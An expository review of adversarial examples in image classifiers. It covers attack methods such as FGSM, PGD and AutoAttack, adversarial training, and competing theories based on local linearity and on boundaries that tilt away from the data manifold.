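# Why neural networks have adversarial examples, and when attacks on them fail

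## What an adversarial example is and what a theory of it must explain

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would judge it as before. In the standard case, changes to a photograph that are too small to see can make a neural network that had recognised the object give a different answer, often with near-total confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to the near-linear behaviour of networks, some to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and some to patterns in the data that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) states that there is no consensus on the mechanism, and *Solving adversarial examples requires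 solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious".

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The same few datasets appear throughout the literature. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet contains larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes.

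### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of the networks they tested was AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier. They took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for a tiny change to each that would make AlexNet label it an ostrich. The altered pictures printed in the paper look the same as the originals, and AlexNet labelled all of them ostriches. The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest colour values in an ordinary image file.

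Their search was an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, find the change $r$ that

$$\text{minimises } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and the last condition keeps the result a valid image of $m$ values. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's error on label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped.

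The result was a surprise because these networks did well on pictures they had never seen, and most people had assumed that such a network must at least be stable under very small changes to the pictures it had seen. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on AlexNet, several MNIST networks and a network trained on frames from YouTube.

### From pixels to a label

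To a classifier, an image is a list of $d$ numbers. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, one number for each of the three colours at each pixel. The network passes the list through its layers and produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label is the class with the largest one. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. For this the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter. The same computation works just as well with the parameters held fixed and the pixels allowed to vary. It then gives, for every colour value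 in the image, the direction in which a nudge would make the network's error worse.

A decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier changes its answer. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ consists of the points where $z_i(x)=z_j(x)$. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) describes the distance from an image to the nearest boundary as the length of the smallest change that alters the image's label. So a correctly classified image has an adversarial example within a given distance if and only if a boundary lies within that distance.

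### Measuring the change

"Small" needs a definition, and researchers mostly use one of two norms. For a change $\delta$ with components $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d$,

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, regardless of how many others change. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$.

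An attacker with the $L_\infty$ budget can move all 3,072 values by eight steps at once, an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, which is more than three times the $L_2$ budget. With the $L_2$ budget, the attacker can instead shift a single colour value by half its range, or shift every value by a little over two steps.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason to prefer $L_\infty$. Image files typically discard everything finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so changes smaller than that should not affect a classifier's output. A budget of 8/255 is well above this threshold, and some researchers think it is too generous. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all attacks of that size. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for a model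 of human vision, chosen so that changes within the budget should not alter the true label.

### How attacks work

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong answer, as with the ostriches. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model, and either submits inputs and looks at the outputs or builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

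The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the attack raised a maxout network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Even with changes this large, the digits stay easy to read because almost all MNIST pixels are either black or white.

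FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point remaining a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes many small steps, with a fresh gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For $L_\infty$, the projection clips each value to its permitted range. If a colour value starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, clipping keeps it between 92 and 108.

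Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It usually starts from a random point inside the budget. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well on average, but PGD turned out to be much too weak against some individual models.

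### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The obvious remedy is to train the network on the attacks themselves. In adversarial training, each round of training first attacks the current network and then adjusts the parameters so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

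The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. How well the training works depends heavily on the quality of the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and cut the error rate under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with large budgets, the networks learned to classify that narrow set of images correctly and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD worked better. Their CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

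That last figure is an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack can miss changes that would fool the model, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The same Mądry network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, because each attack was stronger than the last.

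A defence can therefore look good simply because its inventors attacked it half-heartedly or with badly chosen settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take those choices out of the inventors' hands. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

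- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

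Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. They fixed the budgets at the CIFAR-10 values above and at 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet. They excluded models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The leaderboard also records any outside attack that lowers a model's accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. In the April 2026 copy, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack, while the best adversarially trained one scores 73.71% under attack.

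### Seven facts to explain

Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena that a theory of adversarial examples should explain. They are promoting their own theory, which they say can explain all six, but other researchers have documented the phenomena well. They leave out the fact that random noise is harmless, which a theory should also explain because it rules out the idea that networks are fragile in every direction. A theory that explains only why adversarial examples exist doesn't explain much, since every proposed theory was designed to do at least that.

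1. Nearly every input to an ordinarily trained network has an adversarial example close by. The 0.0% on RobustBench means that AutoAttack found one for essentially every test image that the network had classified correctly.

2. Random noise of the same size usually does nothing. Szegedy and colleagues fooled one MNIST network on every image with changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, while Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on it at all.

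3. The perturbations look like noise. Magnified until they are visible, those made for ordinary networks show a person no recognisable trace of the class that the network now reports.

4. Adversarial examples often transfer. Many of those built on one network also fool others with a different design or different training images, though the rate varies widely.

5. Adversarial training is expensive and lowers ordinary accuracy. With seven PGD steps per update it needs roughly eight times the computation, and Mądry and colleagues saw clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall from 95.2% to 87.3%; *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial loss when it compares robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture.

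6. Adversarially trained networks have more interpretable gradients. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the gradient with respect to the pixels as a picture, and it followed the edges of the object in robust networks and looked like static in ordinary ones; Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found similar gradients in networks made robust by a different method, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

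7. A network trained only on adversarial images with "wrong" labels still learns to classify clean ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an existing network took it for a randomly chosen class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result, which then classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

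## The view that networks are too linear

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets spread densely through input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, and that deep networks have these pockets because they are so non-linear. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that even a linear function is easy to attack when it has thousands of inputs.

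### The argument for a linear score

Take a classifier that computes a score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs plus a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of $s$. An attacker adds a change $\eta$ in which no component is larger than $\epsilon$, and the score moves by $w\cdot\eta$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each input up by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and down by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative:

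$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

If the weights have average magnitude $m$, this equals $\epsilon m n$. It grows with the number of inputs $n$, although no input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

Now suppose that coin flips decide the signs. Most of the contributions cancel. The expected shift is zero, and because the variances of independent terms add, the typical shift is

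$$\sqrt{\sum_i \epsilon^2 w_i^2}=\epsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

The ratio between the two shifts, $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, is at most $\sqrt n$, and it reaches $\sqrt n$ when all the weights have the same magnitude. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the ratio can be as high as 388. If every weight is $+m$ or $-m$ and the budget is one grey level, 1/255, random signs typically shift the score by about $1.5m$, while the attacker's signs shift it by about $590m$. Both perturbations change every colour value by one grey level, which is too little for a person to see. If the weights were drawn from a bell curve instead, the ratio would still be about 310.

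A deep network isn't linear, but the same arithmetic applies if its logits are close to linear across the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because designers prefer mostly linear components, which make networks easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Another, the maxout unit, returns the largest of several linear functions.

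### The evidence they offered

FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation for a linear model, so "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used its success on deep networks as the main evidence that they are too linear. The paper also showed that models don't need depth to have adversarial examples. A logistic regression (a linear score turned into a probability) separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. On all ten digits, a softmax classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network.

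They then moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the maxout network's ten logits. The curves were piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is good evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in small pockets. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as one would expect if random signs cancel. The error under FGSM was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

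For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. FGSM still made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network classified more than 98% of images of pure random noise as some digit with a probability above one half, while the RBF network did this for none of them. The FGSM result is weaker evidence for the linear view than it looks, because FGSM is designed for linear models, and a very non-linear model may resist it but be fooled by a better attack. They also tried deeper models with quadratic units, and every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly.

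### Theorems for random weights

Theorists have worked out mathematically whether networks with random weights, such as those that haven't been trained yet, are linear enough for the argument to apply. They fix an input $x$ with $d$ components, draw the weights from a Gaussian distribution, treat the sign of the single output $f(x)$ as the class, and ask how small a change to $x$ can flip that sign.

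For a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$. Dividing this by $\|x\|$ gives the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and this value is about $1/\sqrt d$. For 150,528 inputs that is 1/388 again. If the colour values have a root-mean-square of half the range, a change of this relative size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about a third of a grey level.

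Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a relative change of about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. An attacker can find it by following the gradient in very small steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, allowed two-layer networks of any width below exponential in $d$ (for ReLU units, the width must also be somewhat larger than $d$), and proved that one gradient step of relative size about $1/\sqrt d$ suffices. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers. Their sufficient size is

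$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{d}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the step fails and $c$ grows exponentially with depth. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then removed the limit on width.

All of these networks are fully connected, whereas most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, using concentration of measure rather than linearity. The proof doesn't show how to find them, and its distances are larger. With $k$ channels at each of $n$ positions, and more positions than channels, it guarantees an adversarial example within a relative distance of about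 $1/k$ of a typical input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduces this distance to about $1/\sqrt{kn}$, or $1/\sqrt d$, where $d = kn$ is the total number of inputs. A single gradient step of that order works with probability at least 95%. The paper also notes that no essentially smaller change can work in general, because a random linear function already needs a change of this size.

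Their proof, in its simpler form with many small steps, shows what local linearity does. Scale the input so that its components are of order one. Then, with high probability:

- the output is at most some constant $a$ in magnitude;
- the gradient at $x$ has length at least some constant $C$;
- within distance $2a/C$ of $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient's length is therefore at least $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. A path of length $2a/C$ that follows the gradient in the direction that brings the output towards zero changes the output by at least $4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so the sign flips. Neither $a$ nor $C$ depends on $d$, while $\|x\|$ grows like $\sqrt d$, so the relative change in the input shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

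The condition on the gradient is local linearity, since a function with a constant gradient is linear. Without such a condition, the gradient could shrink or change direction before the path reached the boundary. Bubeck and colleagues explain why the condition holds in smooth random networks. The second derivative there has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so the gradient changes little until the input has moved a distance comparable to $\sqrt d$, and the boundary is only a constant distance away. The conclusion doesn't require full linearity. Daniely and Schacham show only that the gradient stays large everywhere nearby, and Montanari and Wu need linearity only along the gradient's direction.

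The theorems have conditions that real networks may not meet. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the depth grows as a high enough power of $d$, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem allows smooth versions of the ReLU but not the plain ReLU, and it requires that the number of channels not rise much from layer to layer. The first layer of an image network typically expands the three channels of a colour photograph to several dozen, so the theorem probably does not cover the usual designs.

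### Linear classifiers that resist attack

The factor of 388 compares one perturbation with another, but whether an attack succeeds depends on how large the change in the score is relative to the score itself. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) pointed out that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot\eta$ both grow in proportion to $n$, so their ratio stays the same.

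They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. The linear classifiers trained on the two versions each had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took an $L_2$ change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many dimensions did not make the classifier easier to attack.

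They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives near-zero weights to the pixels in the noisy half and equal weights to those in the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn all 5,000 pixels in the right half mid-grey, and by then a person would also call the image borderline.

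Their remaining objection is that if linearity were the whole cause, we would expect purely linear models to be more fragile than deep networks. Yet even when linear classifiers do fail, as on MNIST, the perturbations that fool them are plainly visible and look like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. The perturbations that fool a deep network on ImageNet are invisible and look like static.

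These objections seem right. In the random-weight case, the weights have nothing to do with the image, so the cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$ and the boundary is very close. But if training has lined the weights up with a large visible difference between the classes, the boundary can be far away in any number of dimensions. High dimension and linearity therefore explain why an attack is so much stronger than noise of the same size. They don't explain how near the boundary is, which Tanay and Griffin attribute to its tilt relative to the data.

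### How linear trained networks are

PGD is a stronger attack than a single FGSM step, even against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The loss therefore cannot be exactly linear across the whole perturbation budget, because if it were, one FGSM step would already be the strongest possible attack.

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. Counting regions is a poor test, however, because the gradient may hardly differ from one region to the next. In random ReLU networks, the path from an input to an adversarial example crosses many of these regions, and the theorems above still hold.

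Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues made a better measurement in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (November 2026). They took seven trained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, and measured how far one can move from an image before the linear prediction is off by more than 10%. In random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. It was even shorter in the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive, and for four of the seven it was at or below the smallest distance they tried, 0.0066 grey levels. Beyond the linear range in that direction, the features moved less than predicted. An attack with a budget of even one grey level therefore works mostly outside the linear range.

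This rules out the claim that trained networks are literally linear over the distances attackers use. It is weaker evidence against the practical claim that they are linear enough for gradient-based attacks to work. An attack can work even if the gradient's prediction of the size of the effect is off by more than 10%, as long as the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the right direction. Also, Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the whole list of features rather than a single class score, which could stay closer to linear.

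### Training for more linearity

The hypothesis seems to imply that a more linear network would be easier to fool. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found the opposite. They measured the departure of the loss from linearity within the budget as

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big| .$$

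In networks trained against one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10. These networks resisted weak attacks but broke under strong ones. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1. Qin and colleagues then penalised $\gamma$ directly, together with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the resulting network kept 51.1% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 48.8% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to stop one-step adversarial training from collapsing.

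Much of the conflict disappears once one asks what is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues were talking about logits, and Qin and colleagues about the loss. Suppose that the correct class's lead over its rival falls steeply and in a perfectly straight line as the attacker moves. The loss stays near zero while the lead is large and then bends sharply upwards, so $\gamma$ is large. Conversely, a loss that is linear near a well-classified image has to be almost flat, because cross-entropy is never negative. If it rose steeply in one direction, it would fall below zero in the other. Applying this to $x-\delta$ gives $\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\le L(x)+\gamma$, and therefore

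$$L(x+\delta)\le 2L(x)+2\gamma .$$

So a small loss and a small $\gamma$ together are enough for robustness. The penalty works by removing the steep, straight logits that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

The shape of the decision boundary fits less well with the claim that networks are too linear. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks directly in input space. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the images and made them flatter. The robust networks were therefore more linear in this respect, and the ordinary networks were fragile because their boundaries were close to the images. For a locally linear score, that closeness depends on the size of the gradient relative to the classifier's lead, so "too steep in too many inputs at once" describes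 the fault better than "too linear".

### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before it has seen any data, so vulnerability does not require a learned pattern. Ordinary training starts from this state and does not specifically reward leaving it. However, a random network's output has no correct sign for a photograph of a cat, so "adversarial example" in these theorems means only that the input is close to a decision boundary.

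Some results partly extend to trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that one gradient step still finds adversarial examples in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights from their starting values. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) showed that badly scaled starting weights can make such networks less robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi and Yehudai, 2022) dropped the lazy assumption for two-layer ReLU networks and showed that, in some settings, training leads to a non-robust network even though a robust one fits the same data. In a small experiment on trained MNIST networks with two to eight layers, Daniely and Schacham found most adversarial examples within a few multiples of $\|x\|/\sqrt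 d$. Because $d$ is only 784 for MNIST, though, three times this distance is already more than a tenth of the image's norm.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. Measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that training changes this considerably. In untrained CIFAR-10 networks, the linear range shrank in inverse proportion to depth, but after training it was nearly the same at every depth. Most of the proofs rely on random networks being close to linear, so it is doubtful whether they extend to trained ones.

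Random weights also cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two fully connected networks with independent random weights have almost perpendicular gradients at the same image, so a small step that changes one network's classification will usually leave the other's output nearly unchanged. Trained networks often do share adversarial examples, and the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on mislabelled adversarial images learned enough from them to classify clean ones. Whatever the perturbations have in common in those cases must come from training.

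## The view that boundaries run close to the data in unused directions

Photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Setting every colour value at random almost always produces static, because real pictures have strong regularities, such as neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Researchers therefore usually assume that the images in a dataset lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has colour values. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found that 98 directions out of 3,072 account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 directions for 95%. Salvatore and colleagues used a measure that allows for curvature and estimated that a single CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions.

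Training lowers the loss on images from the manifold, and that loss does not depend on what the network computes elsewhere. Two networks that agree on every natural image can therefore disagree about points right next to those images. On this view, networks have adversarial examples because their decision boundaries separate natural images correctly but pass very close to them, in directions where natural images hardly vary.

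### A tilted boundary

Take a dataset of two points, $(1,0)$ in one class and $(-1,0)$ in the other. The second coordinate is zero for both, so it carries no information. The obvious boundary is the line $x_1=0$, at a distance of 1 from each point. But every line of the form $x_1+kx_2=0$ also classifies both points correctly, since the score $x_1+kx_2$ is $1$ at the first and $-1$ at the second for any $k$. The distance from each point to the line is

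$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},$$

which for $k=10$ is about 0.1. The shortest way across runs from $(1,0)$ to roughly $(0.99,-0.10)$. Almost all of the movement is in the unused coordinate, and the point where it ends looks nothing like the other class. Nothing in the data favours $k=0$ over $k=10$.

Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They also worked out what happens when the data vary slightly in the second direction. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, with variance 1 in the first and one millionth in the second, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the class of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. Random noise would also often cross such a boundary in two dimensions, but it rarely would in thousands of dimensions.

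This shows that a boundary can tilt without reducing accuracy, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set that don't recur in new data. They replaced 5% of their half-noisy artificial images with pure noise and trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier designed to keep its boundary far from the training points. With regularisation, a penalty that lets it misclassify a few awkward points, the SVM's boundary ended up within 3° of the ideal one. Without regularisation, the SVM separated even the pure-noise images by using tiny accidental differences between them, and its boundary tilted by 87°. Although this classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, as they do for deep networks. On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, weakening the regularisation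 raised the tilt from 4° to 83°, and test accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength.

They guessed that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason. If so, more training data should help, because it reduces overfitting. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained small convolutional networks on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images. The test error fell as the training set grew, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. This counts against overfitting as the main cause, at least for those networks and datasets.

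Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation prevents tilting only if it acts on the raw pixels. After a standard rescaling of each pixel, a well-regularised SVM with a test error of 1.2% was tilted by 86°, because the rescaling had magnified the pixels that hardly vary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The gradient would then point along the manifold, which would explain why the gradients of robust networks follow the edges of objects.

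### The number of unused directions

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) links the problem to codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold. A classifier that resists every change of length up to $\epsilon$ must be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, but the training images all lie on the manifold at its core.

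Adversarial training covers balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the training images, and these fill very little of the tube. For a $k$-dimensional manifold $M$ in $d$ dimensions and a set $X$ of training images, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the balls fill at most a fraction of order

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\epsilon^k\,|X|}{\operatorname{vol}_k M}.$$

Suppose the manifold is flat with 20 dimensions, the space has the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and the training images form a regular grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the manifold itself. The balls then fill about $10^{-20}$ of the tube, because a point at height $\epsilon$ above a gap between training images is more than $\epsilon$ away from all of them.

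The theorem limits what adversarial training can guarantee if the network's behavior outside the balls is unrestricted. Real networks behave less arbitrarily there, and adversarially trained ones resist attacks on many images that were not in their training set.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also ran experiments in which they knew the manifold exactly. They put two classes on concentric circles in a plane, then added coordinates that were always zero. The more coordinates they added, the easier ordinary networks were to attack. With a codimension of 1, 88% of the attacks' perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circles, compared with 97%, 96% and 93% for codimensions of 10, 100 and 500.

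The angles are weaker evidence than they look, because in a high-dimensional space almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle. Random directions would pass the same 10° test about 11%, 41%, 92% and practically 100% of the time. So when the codimension is low, the attacks leave the manifold clearly more often than chance would predict, but at 500 they do so slightly less often.

Spare dimensions alone also don't make a classifier easy to attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, classified essentially all of the attacked points correctly at every codimension. If the training points lie in a plane and an input moves a distance $h$ perpendicular to it, Pythagoras' theorem implies that its distance $r$ to each training point becomes $\sqrt{r^2+h^2}$, so the closest training point stays the closest. Tanay and Griffin's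 enlarged digits also had many spare dimensions and were no easier to attack. Spare dimensions matter only if the classifier responds to them, so we also need to explain why neural networks do.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues have an exact answer for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

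and chooses between two classes by the sign of $N(x)$. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Gradient descent trains the $w_i$, which start as random vectors whose components have variance $1/d$. All the data lie in a flat subspace $P$ through the origin, and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to it.

Each training step changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs. Those inputs all lie in $P$, so the change does too. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. It doesn't affect the network's output on the data, because $\hat w_i\cdot x=0$ for every $x$ in $P$.

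It does have an effect once an attacker steps off $P$. At an input $x_0$ for which $k$ of the hidden units are active, the perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over those units. This sum has $\ell$ components, each with variance $k/(md)$, so its length should be about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}\;\le\;\text{length of the perpendicular gradient}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

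If half the units are active and nine tenths of the dimensions are unused, the typical length is about 0.7, whatever the value of $d$. The input's length grows like $\sqrt d$, but for inputs near the boundary the output grows much more slowly, because training nearly stops once the network classifies the data confidently. So as $d$ grows, the change needed to flip the output's sign shrinks relative to the input, as it does in random networks.

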